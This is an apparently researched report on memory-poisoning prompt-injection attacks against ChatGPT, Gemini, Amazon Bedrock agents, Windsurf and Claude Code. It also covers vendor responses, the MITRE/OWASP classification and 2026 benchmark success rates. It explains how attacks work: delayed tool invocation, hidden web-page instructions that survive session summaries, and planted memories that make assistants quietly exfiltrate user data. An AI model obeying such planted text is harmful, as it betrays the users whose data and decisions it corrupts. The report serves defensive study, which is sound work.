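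By September 2025, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connector, such as the ones for Gmail or Google Drive. This appears to close the first route that Rehberger had reported, sixteen months earlier. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

Radware got around both rules. A file that the user shared in the chat could still write to memory, although its author might be as untrustworthy as the author of an email. The connector rule also applied in only one order, so ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. Radware's file planted two standing instructions in memory. One told ChatGPT to look for the attacker's email and follow its instructions each time the user wrote a message. The other told it to save any sensitive information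 the user mentioned. The user had to share the file only once. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving the account.

Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounty programme, reproduced Radware's attack within days of the first report on 26 September. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware doesn't say whether OpenAI stopped shared files from writing to memory or only stopped the leak that followed.

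### A safety issue or a security flaw?

OpenAI had closed Rehberger's May 2024 report as a "model safety issue", meaning it did not consider the flaw a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that he would have liked to understand the reasoning. The best guide to it is OpenAI's undated bug bounty rules, where the company explains that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly, and often need substantial research. Reports about the content of prompts and responses are out of scope unless the issue also has a security effect that OpenAI can verify directly.

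This position is reasonable because the memory tool worked as designed and nobody had broken into OpenAI's servers or a user's account. The model was wrong about whose request it was carrying out. OpenAI could train it to be more suspicious, but couldn't fix the problem by correcting a line of code. Rehberger's experience partly supports this, since one of his injections stopped working in July 2024 and he soon found another that worked. Tenable calls its findings vulnerabilities, but it also expects that prompt injection probably won't get a systematic fix soon.

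The rules may also explain why OpenAI closed Rehberger's May report but acted on the macOS report he sent in June 2024. Anyone can verify the security effect of a user's messages reaching a stranger's server, and a missing link check in an app is an ordinary bug.

Rehberger's paper *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the damage from prompt injection in terms of three properties of data that security specialists commonly distinguish: confidentiality (outsiders can't read it), integrity (outsiders can't change it) and availability (the owner can use it when she needs to). By that standard, the May report already described a security flaw, because a stranger could change a user's stored data without her permission, and the changes would affect all her later conversations.

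The deletions are his best example. If a web page can wipe a user's memories, she loses data even if ChatGPT never gives her a bad answer, so it is hard to see this as a problem with the content of a response. Hardy's compiler also worked as designed, and the company still lost its billing records.

OpenAI could also address the problem by changing the software around the model, without waiting for a better model. Rehberger had asked it to stop ChatGPT from calling tools automatically once untrusted material was in the chat, and to require the user's confirmation before ChatGPT deleted everything. OpenAI later made similar changes when it separated connectors from memory and launched ChatGPT agent without memory. These changes were blunt and made ChatGPT less convenient, but they were direct fixes of a kind that the bounty rules suggest isn't available.

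OpenAI was right about where the error arises, but Rehberger has the better argument about what to call the result, and other security writers have tended to use his vocabulary. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the flaw a vulnerability without qualification in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), published on Schneier on Security. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) goes further and compares prompt injection to malware, with memory poisoning as the stage at which the malware becomes persistent.

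OpenAI's later statements come closer to this view. In December 2025 it published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) under "Security". The post is about the agent in its web browser and describes discovering and patching exploits. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty programme, for safety, which accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action, even if the problem doesn't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time.

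Rehberger's first attempts through the browser worked only occasionally, so they might have failed that test, but the web pages in his follow-up would have passed it easily. It is less clear whether a false memory counts as a harmful action, because the announcement doesn't mention memory. A plausible false fact that influences a user's decisions months later falls somewhere between wiping her memories, which probably would count, and adding a note that she likes ice cream, which probably wouldn't.

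## What happened with Gemini and Amazon Bedrock agents?

Gemini generally wouldn't use its memory tool while reading outside material, a protection that ChatGPT lacked for documents and images in May 2024. In late 2024, Rehberger got past this protection with a document that delayed the memory write until the user's next message. In October 2025, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, planted instructions in the memory of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock. The attack didn't require the agent to call a memory tool. Google said the risk from Rehberger's attack was low, and Amazon said its customers could already turn on protections that stop Unit 42's.

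### A block that lasted one turn

Rehberger's method predates Gemini's memory feature. In November 2023 he was testing Google Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Bard could use other Google services through add-ons called Extensions. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how an image got the assistant to call the extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube, but the assistant would not call the one for Workspace, which opens the user's emails and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had foreseen this kind of attack and blocked the sensitive tool when untrusted text came in. He noted that other vendors had not yet adopted this approach.

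The block covered only a single turn, meaning one message from the user and the assistant's reply to it. Rehberger prepared an email that told Gemini to wait until the user made another request before using the Workspace extension. After Gemini had retrieved the email, he sent another message, and Gemini brought the text of a private document about cats into the chat. He called this delayed tool invocation. A check limited to one turn at a time can miss the connection, because the untrusted text enters the conversation one turn before the sensitive tool call.

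Rehberger reported this to Google the same month, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. He thought the impact was limited for the time being because Google had already stopped Gemini from leaking data through pictures. He warned that the impact would be high if Google added an extension that could write.

By the autumn of 2024, Google had given paying Gemini users a memory called Saved Info, and Rehberger bought a month's subscription to test it. As he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), he uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Gemini produced a normal-looking summary and offered to tell him more about Einstein. But the summary also included a condition from the document that would make his next reply count as a request to save certain facts about him. He accepted the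 offer, and Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and thought the earth was flat.

Rehberger had agreed to hear more about Einstein, and Gemini treated this as agreement to change its memory of him. A refusal would also have met the condition, although he demonstrated only the acceptance. He compares the attack to phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into doing something harmful, such as typing a password into a fake website. The comparison puts slightly too much blame on the user, because a phishing victim hands over the password herself, while this user gave a sensible answer to a harmless question and Gemini misread it.

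By the time the user replied, the condition had also moved from the uploaded document into Gemini's own summary, where it may have looked more like part of the conversation than like outside material. Tenable found something similar in ChatGPT, which treated instructions as trusted once they appeared in SearchGPT's answer.

The user had two chances to notice. The condition appeared in the summary, and Gemini displayed a clear notice with a link to the Saved Info page when it used the memory tool. Rehberger expected the warning in the summary to become less useful as models produce longer responses, because a stray sentence is easier to miss in them.

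### Google's "low likelihood and low impact"

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Google assessed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. He replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant, because false information in memory might influence later conversations and decisions.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* help explain the assessment. They define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google contrasts this with a security vulnerability, which has a loophole to fix. Abuse risks are often inherent to a feature, so the usual aim is to keep the feature and prevent people from exploiting it at scale.

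"Low likelihood" is a fair description if the test is scale, because an attacker would have needed a paying subscriber to upload his document, ask Gemini about it and then carry on chatting. Rehberger was surely right that the last step was "probably not that difficult" to bring about, but the attacker would still have had to get the document to the subscriber. "Low impact" is harder to accept, because the harm depends on what the false memory contains. An age of 102 does little damage, but a false drug allergy could matter a good deal.

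The choice of category is also questionable. Google already restricted the memory tool when Gemini was reading untrusted text, and Rehberger had found a gap in that restriction. This looks more like a loophole than the misuse of a feature that was working properly. Google could have extended the restriction to the rest of the conversation, but then Gemini would have refused if someone uploaded a lease and asked it to remember her new address. Rehberger proposed a milder fix, in which Gemini would ask the user before saving a memory, as he had recommended for ChatGPT, and before making any other sensitive tool call once untrusted data was in the chat.

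In its ticket, Google left open the possibility that the product team would fix the flaw anyway. Rehberger promised to add any news to his post, and he has added none. Google has rebuilt much of Gemini's memory since then, so the lack of an update doesn't mean the attack still works.

Google's policy on rewards has changed more visibly. In October 2025 it announced a separate bug bounty programme for AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections as such. But it covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data, or that persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. The top reward of $20,000 is for modifying a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps.

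A report like Rehberger's would now seem to be in scope on two counts, because a false entry in Saved Info changes the user's data and stays there. Google also replaced its separate reward decisions for abuse and security with a single panel that pays whichever reward is higher, so the category it gave his report would matter less today.

### The calendar-invitation study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated many more attacks on Gemini. They reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and made them public that August. Most began with a meeting invitation, which put the attacker's text in the victim's Google Calendar as an event title. Gemini read the title when the victim asked about upcoming events. In several attacks, Gemini did nothing harmful until the victim thanked it. It then turned on a boiler, opened the windows of an apartment or started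 streaming video of the victim over Zoom.

A user who thanks an assistant isn't asking it to open the windows, just as a user who expresses an interest in Einstein isn't asking it to save a false age. The study therefore supports Rehberger's finding about delayed invocation, and its results are far more alarming than a false memory about ice cream.

Nassi and colleagues list "long-term memory poisoning" as one of their study's five classes of attack, but they did not perform a second demonstration against Gemini's memory. They included the class for completeness and cited Rehberger's post, and their website credits him with the demonstration.

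The study scores each threat by combining its likelihood with its impact. It rated disinformation through memory as very likely but low risk, the lowest risk rating of any threat it analysed. This is weak support for Google's assessment because the study gives two different ratings for the impact. The effect on the user's safety, a category that includes mental health, is minor in the text but negligible in the summary table. On the study's scale, a very likely attack with a minor impact is a medium risk, the same rating that spam within a single conversation received.

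The scale also gives no explicit weight to how long an effect lasts. Nassi and colleagues mention that a memory could make Gemini always recommend a certain investment. If a single recommendation is a medium risk, it is odd to rank a false memory that could influence months of conversations below it.

To prevent such attacks, the researchers suggest a rule that stops Gemini from updating Saved Info after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. Google's existing protection already did something similar for one turn, so the rule's value depends on how long it blocks updates. The researchers estimate that their proposed defences together would reduce the likelihood of memory poisoning from very likely to unlikely. They based this estimate on their own judgement of how much skill, time and equipment an attacker would then need, and did not test it.

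Google responded more urgently to this study than to Rehberger's report. In a statement that the study reproduces, it said a high-priority effort had led to wider use of confirmations, better handling of suspicious links and classifiers that look for malicious instructions. It said it had deployed these defences before the study became public.

In the longer version of the statement, Google lists the operations that may now need the user's approval: those involving Workspace data, interactions between applications, or control of devices. It doesn't mention memory. Google also tested the defences by rerunning the study's prompts with many variations, but the study contained no memory attack. The classifiers may well catch a document like Rehberger's, and Google may have added a confirmation for Saved Info without announcing it, but Google doesn't confirm either in the statement.

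### A web page in the session summary

Gemini is a finished product, while Amazon Bedrock is a service that other companies use to build their own assistants. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), by Royce Lu and Jay Chen, describes an attack on a travel assistant they built on Bedrock to test the attack. The assistant could book, look up and cancel trips, and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model and kept a separate memory for each user. Lu and Chen used Amazon's default prompt templates and left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter, off.

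The attack exploited compaction, in which Bedrock has a language model summarise the conversation when a session ends or times out. That conversation includes the text of any web page the assistant fetched. The model follows a template, and Amazon's default one contains instructions to include the user's goals and the assistant's actions and never to forget any detail. A developer can rewrite the template and can set the agent to keep summaries for up to a year.

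The page in the test listed popular national parks with their nearest airports, along with instructions that a human visitor couldn't see. In the scenario, an attacker persuaded the user to give the page's address to the assistant, which read the page and answered her question about the parks. The hidden instructions were meant for the model that would summarise the session. The answer looked normal because the assistant left them out, as they had nothing to do with her question.

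The summarising model then wrongly treated part of the web page as its own instructions. It included the attacker's instructions in the summary, under an invented heading that made them look like another goal of the session. The software automatically stores every topic in a summary in the user's memory, with no check that could have caught the mistake.

Several days later, the user returned to book a trip. Bedrock placed the stored summary in the new session's system instructions, as it does with all such summaries. The assistant booked the trip correctly. It also followed the planted instructions and used its web-reading tool to send the booking information to an outside server without telling the user.

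In the Gemini case, the user had to send another message before the write could happen, whereas the Bedrock write happened after the conversation had ended. A developer who tested the Bedrock assistant by reading its replies would have found nothing wrong with the first session and seen only a successful booking in the second. The evidence was in the summary and in the assistant's record of its tool calls.

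### Amazon's reply

Unit 42 discussed the findings with Amazon before publishing them. Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate with existing Bedrock features. In particular, it said that Guardrails protected effectively when a developer applied its policy against prompt attacks.

Lu and Chen largely agreed. They wrote that the attack was not a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform, and that two built-in protections, Guardrails and a pre-processing prompt, could mitigate it. The pre-processing prompt has a model judge the user's input before the agent handles it. But they describe no run with either protection turned on, so their test doesn't show whether the protections would have worked. It does show that a web page could write to this agent's memory through the session summary, and that days later the agent would act on what the page had written. Lu and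 Chen give no success rate or results for other models, so a developer can't tell from the test how likely the attack is.

The pre-processing prompt may not have helped. According to Unit 42, it evaluates whether user input is safe to process, and here the user made an ordinary request to look at a page. The hidden instructions arrived afterwards, when the assistant fetched the page, so the check would have had little evidence of an attack unless the address looked suspicious.

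Guardrails is a more plausible defence, since developers can apply it to web pages as well as to the user's messages. But they have to apply it themselves, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, warns in its guidance that content retrieved from outside is "the most commonly missed surface" when developers set up such checks.

AWS also publishes a scale for judging how mature a customer's defences are. At the second level, the customer has deployed Guardrails, mainly on user inputs and the replies users see, and AWS describes the coverage of tool outputs and memory writes as inconsistent. A company at this level could truthfully report that it uses Guardrails and still leave open the route that Unit 42 used. At the third level, every input has an assigned check and the filtering extends to writes to AgentCore Memory, another AWS memory service. The AWS security blog explains how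 to run Guardrails on tool results. Amazon's reply may be correct for agents whose developers have followed all this advice, but it applies to fewer agents than it first appears to.

The reply also reflects how Amazon divides responsibility with its customers. Under AWS's *Prompt injection security*, Amazon secures the infrastructure and the Bedrock service, while customers secure the applications they build. The same guidance tells them to attach a guardrail to each agent and enable the pre-processing prompt. This division is reasonable in many respects, because only the developer knows which websites a travel assistant needs to open. But Amazon wrote the template that tells the summarising model to keep every detail, and a developer who accepts the defaults may not realise that this includes details from strangers' web pages. The traveller can't tell from the chat whether the company turned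 the filter on.

### A coding assistant with no approval step

In 2025 Rehberger also tested Windsurf Cascade, an assistant for programmers, and found neither Gemini's one-turn block nor a request for approval. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* describes how he put an instruction in a comment, a note in source code meant for human readers. When a developer asked Cascade to analyse the file, it followed the instruction and saved a memory. That memory then caused Cascade to leak details of the conversation through an invisible picture, as in his attack on ChatGPT the year before.

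Windsurf did show a small sign in the corner of the screen, but Rehberger doubted that users would notice it. He said that during his own regular use, Cascade had sometimes added memories that he didn't catch right away. He again recommended asking the user first, as he said two other coding agents, Devin and Manus, already did.

He reported the flaw on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged the report within days but did not answer his later inquiries, so after three months he published his findings without some of the technical details. The company then contacted him and promised to work on fixes, but did not give a date.

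The table lists these cases. It includes the calendar-invitation study for comparison, although that study did not demonstrate a write to memory.

| Case | Source of the text | Write channel | What the user did | Protection in place | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Saved Info, reported December 2024 | Uploaded document | Explicit instruction, delayed by one turn | Asked for a summary, then answered an ordinary question | Gemini generally withheld the memory tool while reading untrusted text | Google: low likelihood and low impact; no fix announced in Rehberger's post |
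| Calendar invitations, reported February 2025 | Mostly titles of calendar events | None demonstrated; the study cites Rehberger | Asked about upcoming events, then often thanked Gemini | Google's listed defences were ineffective or not yet deployed | Google: more confirmations, link checks and classifiers; no mention of memory |
| Windsurf Cascade, reported May 2025 | Comment in a source-code file | Explicit instruction | Asked for an analysis of the file | No approval step; a small on-screen sign | Windsurf: long silence, then a promise of fixes with no date |
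| Amazon Bedrock agent, published October 2025 | Web page with hidden text | Compaction | Gave the assistant the page's address, then returned days later to book a trip | Guardrails available but switched off | Amazon: existing features make the problem easy to mitigate |

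## Has anyone outside research tried it?

The attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock agents were all researchers' demonstrations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying something similar for marketing. They used links, often behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, to get assistants to remember them as trusted sources. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. It counted the attempts but did not measure how many worked.

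### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers found 31 companies trying to influence AI assistants' memory for promotional purposes, according to Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed links in email traffic that opened an assistant with a ready-made prompt, and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose. The companies were in fields that included finance, health, law, software and recipes. The researchers came across the practice while investigating other kinds of prompt injection.

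At the top of the same page, Microsoft reports "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, while the detailed section gives 50 prompts and "more than a dozen" industries. This difference is trivial, but at least one retelling contains a larger error. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* correctly reported 31 organisations. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives over 50 companies, apparently through a mix-up between companies and prompts.

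A typical prompt contained the request advertised on the button, to summarize a page, and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. Several promoted sites about health or finance, where a biased recommendation could do serious damage, and one involved a security vendor.

According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business and none involved hackers or scammers. The stored entries are still a risk because many of the websites also publish comments from the public, and an assistant whose memory marks a site as trusted may give those comments extra weight. Tenable had already used blog comments to get an instruction to ChatGPT.

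### A stranger's words in the user's input box

The software around a model can label a fetched web page as outside text. But when a user clicks a pre-filled link, text that someone else wrote goes into the user's input box, and the model receives it as the user's message.

Suppose the travel page about the ferries had a "Summarize with AI" button, and the woman planning her trip clicked it to get a short version. Her assistant would receive a message, apparently from her, containing a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the booking agency as a trusted source. If the assistant saved the entry, it would be following the user's message, whereas ChatGPT confused a web page with its user in Rehberger's tests. A model that always ranked its user above outside text would therefore save the entry too.

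In Dash and colleagues' scheme, this is a write by explicit instruction, and that channel is working as intended. The error happens earlier, when the software treats the link's text as if the user had written it. Tenable had already found ChatGPT's website doing this in 2025.

Microsoft is not entirely clear about whether the user has to send the prompt herself. It writes that the instructions run automatically when she clicks, but its example shows the prompt in the input box and then skips to the stored memory. If she has to send the prompt, she can read it first, although she may not read to the end of a message that starts by asking for the summary she wanted. She can also see the prompt by hovering over the button before she clicks.

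The disguise also weakens one of the usual defences. Microsoft says one of Copilot's protections is to separate the user's instructions from external content. This should help with hidden text on a web page, but it can't do much about external content that arrives as the user's instructions.

Filtering is more promising here because the companies' requests were explicit. Every prompt told the assistant to remember something or to trust the company in future, which Dash and colleagues would call strong-signal content. Microsoft gives security teams a search for links to assistants with such words in the prompt. If the researchers found their 50 examples in a similar way, they would have missed any company that phrased its request more subtly.

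### What the study measured

The study shows that 31 companies tried this, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved an entry, or whether a saved entry ever changed a recommendation.

Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time as vendors added protections. In multiple cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Microsoft illustrates one successful write, in which a button on a made-up productivity website saved a memory entry naming the site as a trusted source, but it doesn't identify the assistant. It gives no figures for how often assistants later retrieved saved entries or acted on them.

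The harms that Microsoft describes are hypothetical. In its main example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog. Weeks later he asks his assistant which cloud provider to use, and his company commits millions to the one the button promoted. The story is plausible, but Microsoft doesn't report that anything like it has happened. The OECD's entry nevertheless counts the practice as an incident in which harm has occurred, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. This goes further than the evidence does. (The OECD states that entries in the database do not represent its official views.)

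It is also hard to tell how common the buttons are. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not links or emails, and did not say how many links it reviewed. One prompt could be behind buttons on hundreds of pages, and a button would be missing from the sample if nobody had emailed its link. Microsoft's conclusion that the technique was "already widespread" may well be true, but 31 companies are weak evidence for it.

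Microsoft did not name the companies, so they have had little reason to respond in public.

### Why companies do it

Businesses have long competed for a high place in search results, and many now also want AI assistants to cite or recommend them. Microsoft traced the buttons to free tools made for this purpose. One is a code package that adds the buttons to a website, and The Decoder describes another that generates the links. There are also website plugins, so a marketing department can use the technique without knowing how an assistant's memory works. The tools' promoters call them an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", where SEO stands for search engine optimisation.

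These buttons are labelled as offering a summary, with no mention that they also ask the assistant to remember the company. Some of the companies may have thought of this as ordinary promotion, and a button openly labelled "remember us" would not be much worse than a website asking visitors to bookmark it.

Microsoft compares the practice both to manipulating search results and to adware, software that puts unwanted advertisements on a person's device. Adware seems the closer comparison, because the company is trying to edit the user's own notes, and the edit would stay there after she left its website. Manipulating a search engine changes the results that everyone sees, but it doesn't alter anything that belongs to the user.

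### Other evidence from 2026

Security companies have also found prompt injection on live websites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, notes that earlier real cases were mostly mild, such as job applicants hiding messages in their CVs that told an AI screener to hire them. Unit 42 had since detected pages designed to make agents send money, destroy data or approve a scam advertisement. It listed seven aims that nobody had documented in real attacks before, and planting a memory was not among them. Unit 42 had demonstrated its own attack on an agent's memory five months earlier, so it knew such attacks were possible.

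Like Microsoft, Unit 42 knew more about what attackers attempted than about whether they succeeded. It graded the attacks by what the attacker wanted because it had limited information about which methods worked. It knew of no confirmed case of a hidden instruction fooling an ad-checking system in actual use.

In April, Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* presents both reports as real-world evidence of such attacks. Searching a web archive can reveal the instructions people have published, but not what an assistant stored after reading them.

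The promotional buttons may still be spreading. In August, Security Arsenal's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) described "Ask AI" buttons with hidden memory instructions on marketing pages and on pages where companies compare themselves with competitors. This account from one security firm is weaker evidence than Microsoft's sample.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most examples come from security researchers. He thinks this gives organisations time to prepare. His comments appear in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, which was online by early November 2026.

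Kasabji and Microsoft could both be right, since he is talking about attackers and Microsoft found businesses promoting themselves. But the small number of known attacks is only modestly reassuring. As Kasabji points out, memory poisoning may involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find, and a planted entry can stay unused for weeks. Microsoft found the promotional prompts because the companies had put them in links that people sent by email. If a criminal planted a false entry through a shared document, there would be no such link to find.

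### How MITRE and OWASP classify memory poisoning

Security teams use public catalogues of threats to decide what to prepare for. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one called ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. In September 2025, MITRE added an entry called AI Agent Context Poisoning, one of a set of techniques it had developed with Zenity (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025).

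The entry, AML.T0080, has two subdivisions. "Memory" covers changes that carry over into future chats, and "Thread" covers instructions that last for the rest of one conversation. Microsoft calls the whole entry "Memory Poisoning" in its main text, but correctly lists the buttons under "Memory" in its table of techniques.

MITRE's definition includes memories planted through either direct or indirect prompt injection. A pre-filled link resembles a direct injection because its text enters through the user's input box, but it also resembles an indirect one because its author takes no part in the conversation. Microsoft lists these links under prompt injection without specifying which kind. It also lists them as malicious links, a category from MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks.

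ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In July 2026, five months after Microsoft's report, MITRE ATLAS (2026) still graded memory poisoning as Demonstrated, but it graded the theft of data through an agent's tools as Realized.

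The lower grade is defensible, because Microsoft wrote that the companies were not threat actors and did not confirm that a planted memory had affected anyone. It may also be that MITRE hasn't reconsidered the grade, although it has had the chance. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that Microsoft is one of the contributors. The ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by grade, so a security team that looked only at Realized techniques would not see memory poisoning.

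OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as item ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the category also covers the document collections an agent searches and the text in its current context window. Attacks that change an agent's goals are a separate item, ASI01. The ASI06 entry's co-lead explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that ASI06 differs in its persistence, because the system keeps trusting the attacker's content after first reading it.

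The co-lead's example is MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco's researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A developer downloads a project and asks Claude Code for help. Claude Code offers to install missing software packages, and the developer agrees. Malicious content then reaches Claude Code's memory and its hooks, which are scripts it runs automatically. Through memory, the content gets into the system prompt, where it can influence work on other projects, even after the computer restarts.

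Researchers found MemoryTrap, and criminals are not known to have used it. Like the promotional buttons, it changes the assistant's memory without the user asking for that. The developer agreed only to install some packages, just as a reader who clicks "Summarize with AI" asks only for a summary.

After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. The OWASP co-lead considers this the right fix for the route Cisco found. The change reduces the authority of a planted entry, but does not by itself stop an outsider from planting one.

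## How often does it work on recent models?

The available success rates come from experiments, because Microsoft counted only attempts to plant memories. In 2026, several research groups tested recent models with prepared documents and tool results. On most models, a well-crafted text usually planted a false memory. Whether that memory had any effect depended on what the user later asked for, how the system selected memories, and how much else was stored.

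### Three rates that multiply

Because a planted memory has to be stored, retrieved and then used, one success rate says little unless it is clear which stage it describes. Suppose 100 people ask their assistants to read the travel page that names the wrong ferry agency. Ninety of the assistants store the claim. When their owners later ask about ferries, 70 per cent of those 90 retrieve it, which is 63. If 70 per cent of those 63 act on it, about 44 people end up at the agency:

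0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44

Each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage, so a paper could correctly report this attack as 90 per cent or 44 per cent successful.

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if they all come from the same cases. Researchers often measure the stages separately, because a model that stores few false memories leaves too few to test the later stages.

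### How often the false memory is stored

Pulipaka and colleagues published the most detailed test of storage in May 2026. They made 700 pairs, each matching a document with a false memory. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant says, for instance by recording that the user has a favourite brand, a political belief or an invented health condition. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools. The user asked about the document, and a separate language model judged whether any new memory kept the attacker's meaning.

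The table shows how often each model stored the false memory when it wrote to memory through a tool. It also shows how often a memory changed the model's behaviour once the system had retrieved it for a related request.

| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, agent action | Used once retrieved, conversation | Used once retrieved, agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
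| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clear exception. It stored 13 of the 200 agent-action memories (6.5 per cent), although the paper's text gives the number as 15. It also responded differently from the other models when it stored nothing from a document aimed at its conversation. It openly refused in 42 per cent of these cases, so the user learned that something was wrong with the document. GPT-5.5 refused in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases and otherwise almost always answered the question without mentioning the planted text.

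These rates are for an attack text the researchers had tuned. In the conversation tests, a simpler text adapted from earlier work succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on the two GPT models and never on Claude, but 62 to 79 per cent of the time on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 therefore resisted the simpler text almost completely, even though the tuned one nearly always worked on it.

The setup around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory in the style of Claude or Gemini, so the 99.8 per cent it reached in a ChatGPT-like setup is partly due to that setup.

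With a separate memory manager, storage rates for the conversation memories ranged from 13.6 per cent with Claude as the assistant to 86.4 per cent with DeepSeek. The manager received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so a false memory could reach it only if the assistant had repeated the claim. The rates also depended heavily on the manager. Given the same conversations in a smaller test on 70 documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8 per cent. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five managers, so another manager might well have given lower rates.

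Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in areas such as email, web browsing and calendars. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34.25 per cent of cases and Hermes in 66.67 per cent. Since the model was the same, the difference has to come from the agents' software and prompts, and Hermes is designed to save more freely.

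The gap was widest for plain false facts, like the claim about the ferry agency. OpenClaw stored these 8.33 per cent of the time and Hermes 64.50 per cent. On OpenClaw, commands that waited for the user to say something like "yes", as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini, worked 67.89 per cent of the time, compared with 18.25 per cent for immediate commands.

Software that sends whole sessions to a memory system stores unwanted instructions even more often. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. The researchers added an unwanted instruction to one tool result. After each task, the software passed a record of the session, including everything the agent's tools had returned, to the memory system. Four of the systems kept some trace of the instruction in about 98 or 99 per cent of runs. Mem0, which extracts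 separate facts and discards the rest, kept a trace in 61 per cent. The test counted even a fragment of the instruction as stored, which is a looser standard than Pulipaka and colleagues used.

The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better when it chose what to save. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly with ten runs each. The user asked an agent to look up company rules and save any it found, and a planted document told the agent to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. Luna saved something in every run but never the attacker's address. The attacks differed too much for a strict comparison, but a model's caution can't help much if the software saves the whole session regardless.

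In Leong's other results, 17 of the 22 OpenAI and Google model versions stored the outside address in every run, but Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models seldom stored it. When Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did, the entry was always a security warning, so counting every saved address as a successful attack would overstate the success rate.

### How often it comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether the false memory was retrieved and used in 400 later sessions, made up of 200 conversations and 200 agent tasks. In each group, 100 requests were related to the false memory and 100 were unrelated. For the ferry claim, a related request would be to book a crossing, and an unrelated one would be to get help with a tax form.

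In the main tests, a separate model picked the entries that looked relevant. It retrieved the false memory for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests and 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. This is good retrieval, because a system that finds a user's real peanut allergy when she asks about restaurants will find an invented one just as reliably.

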